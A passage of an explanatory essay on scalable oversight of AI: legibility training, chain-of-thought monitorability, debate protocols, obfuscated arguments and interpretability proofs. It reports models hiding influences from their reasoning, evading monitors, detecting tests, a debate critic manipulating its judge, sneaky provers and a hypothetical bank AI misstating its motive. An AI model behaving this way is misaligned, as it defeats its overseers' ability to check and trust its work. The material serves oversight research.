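Kim and Lee tried to train AI systems to give reasons that weaker checkers can follow. They also changed the definition of completeness. The original definition requires the prover to be right about everything, but a system can get some problems wrong and still give checkable solutions to the rest. Their definition therefore requires only that if the prover's solution π(x) to a problem x is correct (c(x, π(x)) = 1), the verifier accepts it (v(x, π(x)) = 1).

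They first trained a *solver* only for right answers and then kept it fixed. A *translator* rewrote the solver's solution to convince the verifier, with a penalty if it changed the answer. A sneaky translator argued for wrong answers, and it was given the right answer so that it could avoid it. The solver and translators were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion.

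On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. A single prover trained for both goals, much as in the OpenAI experiment, reached only 22.3%. The tax disappears on these figures because the translator's reward requires it to keep the solver's answer, which it did 99.8% of the time, so the two accuracies were bound to be almost the same. Kim and Lee did not test whether people can check the translations, which is the harder question. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

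Kim and Lee's comparison may also overstate the tax. The untrained model scored 9.6%, so joint training achieved about 27% of the solver's gain, compared with about half in the OpenAI experiment. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the joint prover may also have done worse because it could not reason before writing its proof. Letting it reason first might recover some of the accuracy without a separate translator.

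Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it gives the same answer as the solver, even if it doesn't give the solver's reasons. A translator could therefore replace a lucky guess with a proper derivation, much as GPT-6 Astra turned a faulty proof into a correct one in Lean. This helps an overseer who only wants to check the answer. Whether overseers also need to know how the solver reached it is a separate question.

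The wrong answers are a bigger concern, because the solver is wrong on 43% of the problems and the translator has to write up a false conclusion each time. The translation could hide the error instead of making it easier to find. The reward discourages this. When the solver is wrong and a translation is already more convincing than average, making it more convincing lowers its reward. Only a test with human readers could show whether that is enough.

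### Three ways to measure legibility

The most direct way to measure legibility is to ask people to find errors, as Kirchner and colleagues did. This is slow and expensive, and the results apply only to similar readers who have similar time and face similar mistakes. Researchers also have to know which solutions are wrong, which is difficult for problems at the edge of human knowledge. Two cheaper measures use language models instead of people.

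In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a model rate chains of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the user can read and follow the text, which must be in the language of the question. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the answer.

| Chain of thought (final answer: 5) | Legibility | Coverage |
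|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras's theorem and calculates √(3² + 4²) = √25 = 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the full reasoning in German for an English question | 0 | 4 |
| Says only that it must compute √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Reasons correctly, then rejects the result because of an invented "Newton's law of triangles" | 4 | 4 |

The last example gets full marks because it contains the correct reasoning and a reader can follow it, even though the chain later contradicts that reasoning. These scores therefore measure whether people can read the reasoning, and are little evidence of whether they would notice errors in it. The rater also sees only chains that led to right answers. Emmons and colleagues excluded the rest because models that fail at a hard problem often write confused text, so the scores would partly reflect ability rather than readability. But this leaves out the chains in which an overseer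 would be looking for a mistake.

All five models that Emmons and colleagues tested scored above 97% for legibility and above 95% for coverage on hard problems. The choice of rater made some difference. Qwen3 235B, an open model, scored 97.3% for legibility with one version of Google's Gemini as the rater and 93.6% with another. The scores also depend on which steps the rater treats as too obvious to need stating, and a strong model may treat more steps as obvious than a person would. Emmons and colleagues stress that the scores apply to models that aren't trying to hide anything. They advise developers not to train models on these scores, since a model could learn to score well without becoming easier to follow.

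*Transfer utility* measures how useful a strong model's reasoning is to a weak one. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school admission questions. They took the chains that led to right answers, cut them off after different percentages of their steps, and had two small models finish the problems. Transfer utility is the small models' average accuracy across the cut-off points.

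Suppose there are five cut-off points and the small models' accuracy rises from 20% to 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, for an average of 60%. If the chain skips the important steps and gives the answer only at the end, accuracy might stay at 20% until the last point, for an average of 36%. A chain that opened with the answer would score close to 100%, so a second measure records how evenly the small models' first right answers are spread along the chain.

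The full results are more mixed than the paper's abstract, which says that the highest-performing models rank lowest for transfer utility. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, 81%, and came 11th for transfer utility. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek R1, which tied for third in accuracy at 70%, came first and third for transfer utility, and the model that came last had middling accuracy. Across all 12 models, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39, which Roytburg and colleagues call weak. Length was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.68, meaning that the models that wrote the most usually gave the small models more help. But people with 45 seconds to check a solution might well prefer a shorter one.

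Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether models whose reasoning helps small models finish problems produce reasoning that is easier to check for errors. They gave small models complete chains, some with planted errors, and asked whether the reasoning was correct. On competition maths, when the small models judged a chain incorrect, they were more often right if it came from a model with high transfer utility (a rank correlation of 0.90). On the science questions, this relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. The researchers suggest that the small models didn't know enough science to check the facts, however clearly the chain presented them.

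Planted errors also made one model look much easier to oversee than it was. For GPT-OSS-120B's maths solutions, a combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was 0.83 with planted errors and 0.47 with the model's own. The model's own errors came from harder problems, which accounts for some of the drop, but Kimi-K2-Thinking's score fell only from 0.93 to 0.80. The study had no human readers, so we don't know whether people would rank the models in the same order.

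The two automatic measures can give very different results. Emmons and colleagues' rater gave GPT-OSS-120B 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage, but small models got little help from its reasoning. The rater was a large, capable model that could fill in missing steps, so a chain of thought that it rates as complete can still have gaps for a weaker reader.

### Reasoning that people can't read

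The near-perfect ratings are also hard to reconcile with *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025). Of the 14 models in that study, DeepSeek R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave a coherent final answer. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. R1 and R1-Zero were trained from DeepSeek-V3, which almost never wrote illegible text. This suggests that reinforcement learning caused the illegibility.

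How often this happens is less certain. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a repeat of the R1 test on science questions, with the model running on a different company's servers. The average illegibility score was 2.30, compared with 4.30 in the original test. No response scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original. Some of the gibberish may therefore have come from how one company ran the model. A model's legibility score may not hold for every service that offers the model.

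The illegible text may still help models answer questions. Accuracy fell heavily when Jose gave models only the legible parts of their reasoning, and legibility was worse on harder questions. But among many responses to the same question, the less legible ones weren't noticeably more or less likely to be correct. Jose concludes that the text probably carries meaning for the model but may be no more effective than plain language. If so, developers might be able to restore legibility without losing much accuracy.

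Sullivan and Koller (2026) are more pessimistic. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, they explain why training for right answers allows a model's language to drift. The reward is the probability that the model gives the right answer y to a problem x, which is the sum of π(y | x, z) × π(z | x) over all possible chains of thought z. Any change in the chains that leaves this sum the same doesn't affect the reward. A model trained to imitate written examples, however, is penalized when its chains stop resembling them, which limits how far its language can drift.

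Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can achieve, and infer that developers can't make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance on the hardest tasks. This conclusion goes further than the proof. They measure drift by the *KL divergence* from human text, which grows without limit as a model becomes less and less likely to produce something people write, even if it is a mistake. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model reasons in exactly the same words but gives the wrong answer only 1% of the time. Its drift is 0.14. If it gives the wrong answer one time in a million, its drift is 1.06, but its reasoning is just as readable.

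Sullivan and Koller accept that drift can occur entirely in the answers. They reply that on a problem people usually get wrong, a model that copied human reasoning would have to give right answers after bad arguments, so its words would no longer mean what they appear to mean. But a model could instead write good arguments in plain English, and their measure would count that as drift too. They also say the theorem doesn't establish how much drift training requires in practice.

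Experiments are better evidence that making reasoning more readable can reduce performance. Sullivan and Koller recount that DeepSeek's developers found this when they penalized a model for mixing languages during training. In Sullivan and Koller's own experiments, models drifted further when rewarded for right answers than when imitating examples, if the task required something the original model couldn't already do. Separate training runs from the same starting model also developed different language habits. This could weaken oversight by AI verifiers as well as by people, because even a model trained on the same tasks might not be able to follow another's reasoning.

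OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses imperfect proxies to predict that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

A translator could still give overseers a legible justification for an answer that a model reached through unreadable reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues see a further advantage in leaving the chain of thought alone, because training it to look good might teach a model to hide its intentions. With a translator, overseers could check the justification but couldn't read how the model reached the answer.

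## Can an overseer check an argument too long to follow as a whole?

A translated justification helps an overseer only if they can check it. Some justifications may be too long to check, or may rest on facts the overseer cannot test. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote about both problems.

He uses *informed oversight* to mean the task of rewarding a system that may know more about its own actions than the overseer does. The rewards encourage good actions only if the system can't predict the overseer's mistakes, because otherwise it can get more reward by exploiting them. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, points out that this task is hard even when the overseer is smarter than the system. A professor may be smarter than a student and still not know that the student copied a paragraph from an obscure book.

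Christiano calls information *inaccessible* if people can't check it and a system wouldn't report it just from having learned to report things they can check. He applies the word to facts, not to justifications. Anyone can check a system's prediction of what a bank statement will show. But if someone may have tampered with the statement, it is harder to find out how much money is really in the account, even if the system has the correct figure. Training the system to give plausible answers doesn't help, because it could learn to give whatever answer the overseer would find most believable. An overseer who can't follow a proposal must then either refuse it, and perhaps lose something valuable, or approve it on trust.

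### Small steps and an opponent

One response is *decomposition*, breaking a hard question into smaller ones until a person can judge each of them. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each takes a minute to check, and the conclusion depends on all of them. Checking everything would take nearly 17 hours. If one step is false and the overseer has time to check only 20, chosen at random, the chance of finding it is 2%. A 95% chance would require checking 950. But an opponent who knows where the mistake is can name the step, and the overseer then has to check only that one.

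In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and developers train each of them to win. A debater can claim that both halves of a long argument are correct without writing out every step, and its opponent chooses which half to dispute. Ten such splits reduce 1,024 steps to one, and thirty are enough for a billion. Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge with little computing power could use this method to settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

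*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the function line by line, and the reviewer objects to one line, which calls a library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up which version is in use, without understanding the rest of the code.

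### When neither side can find the mistake

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics problems. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the problems were hard for them. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

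RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, provides a simple illustration. A test like the one based on Fermat's little theorem easily shows that it is composite, but nobody is known to have factored it. A dishonest debater could claim that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could say which one to dispute for any X could find the factors.

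Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, since a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. The general method is more troubling. In an equivalent form of their example from logic, a debater defends a false claim X by picking a statement B that nobody knows to be true or false, and asserting "X or B" and "X or not B". Together they imply X. Because X is false, exactly one of the assertions is false, but finding out which requires knowing whether B is true. The debater can then split each assertion in the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, exactly one of which is false.

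The judge can't easily tell this from an honest argument with 1,024 true steps. In both cases, one side says the argument is sound, and the other says it contains a mistake but can't find it. If the judge checks 20 random steps, all of them will be true in the honest case, and there is a 98% chance that all of them will be true in the dishonest case.

The honest arguments in the physics debates were long too. Two of them had around 30 points before the debaters had worked out even half of each argument. Where the debaters had reached points small enough to judge, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single point, a requirement Barnes and Christiano call probably unreasonable.

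Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a large argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only if it has many. Suppose a 1,000-step argument fails only if at least 150 steps are false. If it does fail, checking 20 steps at random finds a false one about 96% of the time. But they believe that many important decisions can't rest on arguments of either kind. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things its safety case would need.

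### Asking for probabilities instead of mistakes

One solution is to make the prover write out the complete argument, but that gives up the main advantage of debate. Brown-Cohen and Irving, with Georgios Piliouras, proposed another in 2025, *prover–estimator debate*. The opponent becomes an *estimator*, who doesn't have to find the mistake and only has to say how likely each claim is. The debate goes as follows:

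1. The prover answers the main question yes or no. The estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes, and the prover earns a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. These imply a new probability for the current claim. If the new figure is higher than the old one and the prover had called the old one too low, the prover gains the difference on average. If the prover named the wrong direction, it loses the difference.
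4. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to the second step.
5. When the current claim is simple enough, the human judge decides whether it is true. The prover gains or loses by the same rule, with the judge's verdict in place of the new probability.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and the stakes rise with each round.

To see why obfuscation no longer helps the prover, suppose it claims that a very large composite number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains the smallest factor. After a quick test, the estimator says that the number is certainly composite and that exactly one of the ten claims is false. It gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. These answers are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from comparing them. It can still pick a range and say that 90% is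 too low. If neither side knows where the factor is, the prover gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero. To gain on average, it must predict the estimator's mistakes, and informed oversight requires the overseer to prevent that.

### The price in rejected arguments

An estimator can use the same tactic against an honest prover. Suppose all 1,000 steps of an argument are true, but the estimator says the conclusion is false because exactly one step is wrong, and gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true. Whichever step the prover picks, the judge finds it true and the prover gains only 0.001. The estimator is barely penalized, even though it was completely wrong about the conclusion.

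Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need the argument to be *stable*. A way of splitting a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. For the 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000, since a 0.1% chance of error in each step can be enough to overturn the conclusion.

Their example of a stable argument is a review of medical studies. Suppose 20 of 30 studies support a drug, and the prover claims that more than half do. The claim is false only if at least five of the 20 are flawed. An estimator that rates the claim as certainly false must therefore give at least one of those 20 studies a 25% or higher chance of being flawed. The prover can pick that study, and if the judge finds it sound, the prover gains at least 0.25. In this example, ρ is 4.

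The main theorem has two parts, where d is the number of times the argument can branch:

- *Completeness*: if a prover can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is ρ-stable, it has a strategy with an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator.
- *Soundness*: for every prover there is an estimator, using only moderately more computation, that holds the prover's average payoff to at most P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. P is the share of questions the prover answers correctly, and η is an allowance for error that can be as small as one likes, at the cost of more computation.

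Ignoring η, a prover that is right 60% of the time can thus get at most 60% of the payoff that an honest prover with stable arguments can count on, so training provers to maximise payoff should favour right answers. An unstable argument for a false claim still loses, because soundness doesn't depend on stability, but an unstable argument for a true claim may also lose, even if both sides know the claim is true.

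This guarantee is weaker than that of Freivalds' test. It holds on average over many questions, not for each one, and it assumes that the final human verdicts are right. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. It constructs one by a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it, and developers have to hope that ordinary training will find something similar. The amount of computation the proof allows the estimator also grows eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round. With 30 studies in one round, that factor alone would exceed 10²⁷, so the prover would have to group them.

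Splitting doesn't make a fragile argument easier to check, either. If the prover keeps halving an argument of 1,024 essential steps, there are ten successive splits, each with ρ = 2, so the guaranteed payoff is 1/2,048. Developers might then need on the order of a thousand debates to get a useful training signal, about as many as there are steps to check.

The 2025 version of the theorem had a faulty proof because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, the chance of one subclaim given others. Three researchers who later joined the project found and repaired the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

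In a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Beth Barnes admired the mathematics of the original proposal but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The difficulty, she wrote, was to accept honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones. Soundness had never been difficult, because a judge can always ignore any argument that might be obfuscated. Prover–estimator debate does accept some long arguments that a cautious judge would have to ignore, and it gives provers a reason to look for stable ones. But Barnes is right that it doesn't distinguish honest but fragile arguments from obfuscated ones, and it rejects both.

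### Proofs that a verifier can sample

Mathematical proofs are often fragile in this sense, since one wrong step can ruin the proof. But in the early 1990s, computer scientists showed that random checks can work for any formal proof if the prover first rewrites it as a *probabilistically checkable proof*. The verifier reads a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. It always accepts a correct proof. If the claim is false, it rejects at least half the time, whatever the prover has written, so the chance that a false claim passes 20 independent checks is below one in a million.

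The rewriting spreads each error over the whole text. Part of the method uses a table that records, for every possible selection of digits from a list of zeros and ones, whether the selection contains an odd number of ones. Changing one digit in the list changes half of the table, because half of all selections include that digit. Freivalds' test benefits from a similar effect. As in that test, the prover must commit to the text before learning where the verifier will look.

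All this requires a fully formal claim. The rewriting turns each step into equations that either hold or don't, and equations cannot show whether a medical study was well designed. Even for a formal claim, the overseer must confirm that the specification is right, and the rewritten proof would not help anyone understand the argument. For arguments that mix formal and informal claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having provers supply Lean proofs for the mathematical subclaims and using prover–estimator debate for vaguer ones that rest on many pieces of evidence.

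### Debates in practice

*Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the design of the best-known experiments of 2023 and 2024, in which judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they hadn't read. Julian Michael and co-authors (2023) found that human judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% of the time after hearing from a single consultant, who might be arguing for either answer. With language models as debaters, Akbir Khan and co-authors (2024) found that human judges were right 88% of the time and weaker models acting as judges 76% of the time, compared with 60% and 48% when they saw no arguments.

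These are large gains, but the judges' main handicap was that they lacked the text, and the debaters could quote it to them. A judge who has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning may benefit less from debate. Zachary Kenton and co-authors (2024) found mixed results with model judges when the debaters had no more information than the judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) claimed to be the first to improve judges' accuracy by training models to debate, after an earlier attempt had failed.

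Google DeepMind has since tested debate with stronger models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics through reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, its scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. When a second model criticised each solution first, accuracy peaked higher and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy with the judge alone and the best accuracy with known answers.

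The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In a post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the critic pointed to specific mistakes, but also used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution had a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs that did not limit the length of the critic's visible criticism. They acknowledge that the limit may also keep the critic from making some substantial objections.

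In this design, people write the rules of the debate and audit the results, but they don't judge individual answers. After training, the developers keep only the solver's first response, so users get answers from a better-trained system but no justification that an opponent has tested. The method also depends on both models trying to win. Two models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge.

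Results from other recent experiments differ on whether longer debates help. *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that on code, logic and mathematics, a single criticism helped model judges as much as a full exchange of rebuttals. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini debated before weaker judges, and extra rounds helped when the debaters had begun to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The results may differ because the debaters were under different pressure. The critic in the first experiment was free to agree with the solution, while the second experiment selected the best of several attempts. The second paper's summary reports that choosing from ten attempts raised accuracy by 20–40%, but that improving the critic as well as the solver made no detectable difference.

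Prover–estimator debate has less support so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train the 2025 version with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, and its prover's average reward was mostly negative. Guan and Hou say the result doesn't refute the protocol, but they also say the failure isn't due only to scale. They have little evidence for the second claim. All their models were small, the 1-billion-parameter prover hardly changed during training, and in a sample debate the 3-billion-parameter prover's subclaims were barely relevant to the claims they were supposed to support.

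Guan and Hou also did not test whether the protocol resists obfuscated arguments. Irving replied to Barnes that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Better average accuracy on competition problems is therefore poor evidence that debate can handle a long argument whose flaw nobody can find.

### Does access to the steps give access to the argument?

There is a good case that an overseer can check such an argument one step at a time. If every step follows from earlier ones, the conclusion follows from the premises, so a thousand reviewers who each check one step can establish as much as one who checks them all. However, Barnes and Christiano found debaters whose claims were each true but misleading in combination. They dealt with this by adding a question to each round about whether its claims really support the answer, so the debaters could also argue about how the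 claims fit together.

But a judge in a debate checks far fewer than a thousand steps. If the opponent points to a false step, the judge can confirm the mistake and has good reason to reject the argument. If the opponent finds nothing, the judge has to assume that it would have found a mistake if there were one. Suppose half of all arguments contain a mistake and the opponent finds 90% of mistakes. An argument that survives then has about a 9% chance of containing one. If the opponent finds only 10%, the chance is 47%, barely lower than the 50% before the debate. Developers could estimate how often the opponent finds mistakes by planting errors, but planted errors can be much easier to catch than a model's own, as Roytburg and colleagues found with GPT-OSS-120B.

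One objection is that an overseer can check every step and still not see why the conclusion holds. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman of Anthropic sets a higher standard for human-moderated debates between AI systems. He hopes that each answer people rely on will rest on a context in which a human "fully understood why that answer is correct". The judge who looked up the library version falls well short of this standard, because she can't say what the code does and so can't tell whether it is the program the company wanted.

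Bowman's standard may exclude much of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument whose every step a layperson could verify. Experts rely on concepts and instincts built from many cases. An explicit argument for laypeople may be far longer than the expert's own reasoning, and its mistakes may be no easier for the expert to spot. An AI system that has learned from data could be in the same position. Debate would then give the overseer small steps to check, but the whole argument might have little to do with how the system reached its answer.

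## Does the overseer also need to know how the system reached its conclusion?

A *justifying* reason counts in favour of an action, while a *motivating* reason is what moved someone to take it. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of John, who fears he has a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. His wish to be tested explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting other patients at risk.

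An AI system may have no motives in the human sense. For a system, a motivating reason is a factor that made a difference to its output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. That account justifies the answer but isn't faithful, because the model didn't reach the answer that way.

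### The case for justification alone

Babic and colleagues argue that people affected by a system's decisions need justifying reasons but not motivating ones, partly because programs meant to explain opaque models fail to explain them. One widely used program, LIME, takes a single decision, such as refusing a loan to an applicant called Steve, and fits a simple linear formula that gives the same result. Steve may then hear that he would have got the loan with a higher income. Another applicant, Stacey, would get a formula with different weights, because a linear formula can match a nonlinear model near one case but not everywhere. Steve's formula doesn't show what the model computed or that refusing him was fair.

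They also argue from medicine, as London does, that trust doesn't depend on understanding. People trust paracetamol because of the trials it has passed and the institutions that approve drugs. Understanding can even destroy trust. In their example, a simple and open algorithm allocates donor organs fairly, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car.

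Babic and colleagues model oversight on an American appeals judge. She accepts the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, even if she suspects that something else moved him. Similarly, they would call an AI system justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes benefits and harms. A patient who is low in the queue for a kidney should hear about medical need, the chance of success and expected years of life. The authors think people have to work out these reasons, because they doubt that a program could do the moral reasoning. In the paper's abstract, they conclude that a justifiable model can be trusted even if nobody can explain it. In the main text, they also require the model to be reliable, which is better, because a good justification for one decision doesn't show that the next decision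 will be good.

The analogies support less than this. We can apply drug trial results to later patients because paracetamol acts the same way inside and outside a trial, which may not be true of a system that can recognise a test. Babic and colleagues also concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeals judge. It would matter even if the written judgment looked sound, because a bribed judge may leave out anything that counts against the ruling.

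The red sports car rule is a problem for them too, because people can object to it only if they know about it. If the algorithm were opaque, the hospital could still give most patients good reasons for their places in the queue. To discover the rule, someone would have to compare patients' outcomes by the cars they drove.

### A theorem and a favour

If a system claims that a theorem is true, and Lean has accepted a proof and someone has confirmed the specification, the overseer doesn't need to know how the system found the proof, just as they don't need to know how it found the factors of 8,051. That information may still matter for deciding who gets credit or whether to expect a proof of the next theorem. But nothing the system left out can undermine this proof, because adding premises to a valid argument never makes it invalid.

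Now suppose a bank's AI system moves a customer's savings into a different fund and tells her, "I took this action for your benefit." It adds, truthfully, that the fund has low fees and suits her retirement date. Unlike the premises of a proof, these reasons can be weakened by a further fact, such as that a cheaper fund would suit her equally well. The system has also made a claim about its motive, which is false if it chose the fund because the bank earns a commission, even if the customer ends up better off.

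An overseer has a practical reason to care about a system's motive, because it helps predict what the system will do next. Suppose the fund that pays a commission is also the best choice for 90 out of 100 customers. A system that follows commissions and one that follows customers' interests will choose the same fund for those 90 and different funds for the other ten. An auditor who compared every available fund for every customer would catch the bad choices and could ignore the motive, but one who reads only a few files and the reasons in them would probably miss them. The less completely overseers can check a system's conclusions, the more they need to know about how it reaches them.

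The auditor could also invent customers whose interests conflict with the commission. This is a good test unless the system detects that it is being tested. In *Returning to ARC*, the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes that AI systems already detect when people are evaluating them. If tests aren't conclusive, the auditor needs evidence about how the system reached its conclusion.

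### How much the chain of thought reveals

The easiest evidence to get is the system's chain of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the answer the hint suggested, they knew the hint had influenced it, and they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

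These are models from early 2025, and following a hint takes little thought. A model that needs to write out its steps to solve a problem is less able to leave them out. Emmons, Jenner and co-authors (2025) tested this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. On tasks that required written reasoning, models could hide what they were doing from a monitor only with substantial help, such as detailed instructions on how to do so.

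So a chain of thought is better evidence of how a system solved a hard problem than of why it made an easy choice. The bank's system could prefer the fund with the commission without mentioning the commission in its reasoning. Suppose half of all such systems follow commissions, a quarter of those mention it in their reasoning, and none of the others do. An auditor who finds a mention knows that the system follows commissions. If she finds none, the chance that it does falls only from 50% to 43%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

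### Turning an explanation into a proof

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* look for the process in the network itself by working out which algorithm its weights carry out. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds is an example. Babic and colleagues dismiss this approach as misleading, but most of their argument concerns programs like LIME, which fit a second model instead of examining the first one's workings. Researchers can still be wrong about what they find inside a network.

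*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test of whether researchers understand how a model works. If they do, they should be able to use that understanding to prove something about the model's accuracy with less work than trying every input.

Researchers trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and give the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. In a transformer, *attention* determines how much each part of the input contributes to the output. In these models, adding 1 to a number multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4. Given 12, 62, 60 and 5, a typical model gave 62 about twelve times as much attention as 60. It then copied the number that received the most attention.

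Each proof starts with a general argument that, for any model of this design, a certain calculation on the weights never gives a number higher than the model's true accuracy. To complete the proof, the researchers run that calculation on a particular model. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the calculation takes.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
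|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it tries every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The division of the model into separate parts | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The whole mechanism, with careful estimates | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The whole mechanism, with a cruder way of adding up the parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

The 34-million-step proof saves work because attention averages the contributions of different numbers. For example, the model is right on the input 62, 30, 5, 12 if it is right on every input that ends in 12, has 62 as its largest number and contains at most one other number, either 30 or 5. The proof therefore doesn't have to check every mixture.

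The shortest proofs also use the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size. They put all small enough numbers in one group and check only the worst case. If the worst case fails, the proof counts the whole group as errors, even if the model gets most of them right. This is why the guaranteed accuracy can fall to 70% for a model that is almost always right.

Gross and colleagues measured understanding by counting how many numbers someone would still need to describe the model's behaviour after accepting the proof's assumptions. The count was about a billion for the proof that tries every input, about 16,000 for the 34-million-step proof, and between 4,000 and 8,000 for the shortest ones. They also learned about the models from the short proofs. When they replaced part of the calculation with an average over all possible final numbers, the guarantee hardly changed, so that part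 of the model must depend very little on the final number. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was higher for models whose attention was closer to the simple pattern assumed in the proof.

The evidence linking short proofs to understanding is suggestive but not firm. Much of the difference in length is between broad kinds of proof, and the shortest ones in the main results all take between 2 and 4 million operations. Gross and colleagues say that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. But the method lets overseers rely on a guarantee without reading the explanation behind it, although the researchers who build the proof have to understand that explanation. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, a verifier program can take an explanation from any source and return a worst-case guarantee. If the general argument is sound, a mistaken explanation can weaken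 the guarantee but can't make it false.

The main obstacle is that small errors add up. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of a model separately, each approximation was close, but they had to assume in the proof that the errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the guarantee worthless. Suppose each of 100 steps may be off by 1 in either direction. The worst total is 100, although independent random errors would typically add up to about 10. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it includes a reason why the errors cancel, and there may be no short one. Wu and co-authors (2024) have since applied the method to small networks that learned to combine elements of mathematical groups, but these are far simpler than language models.

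The method also needs a specification, which for the bank's system would mean a formal definition of a customer's benefit.

### Explanations simpler than the model

"It gives the largest number" is a good short description of these small transformers, but it is wrong on the roughly 13,000 inputs, out of 16.8 million, where they make mistakes. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that any description much simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere.

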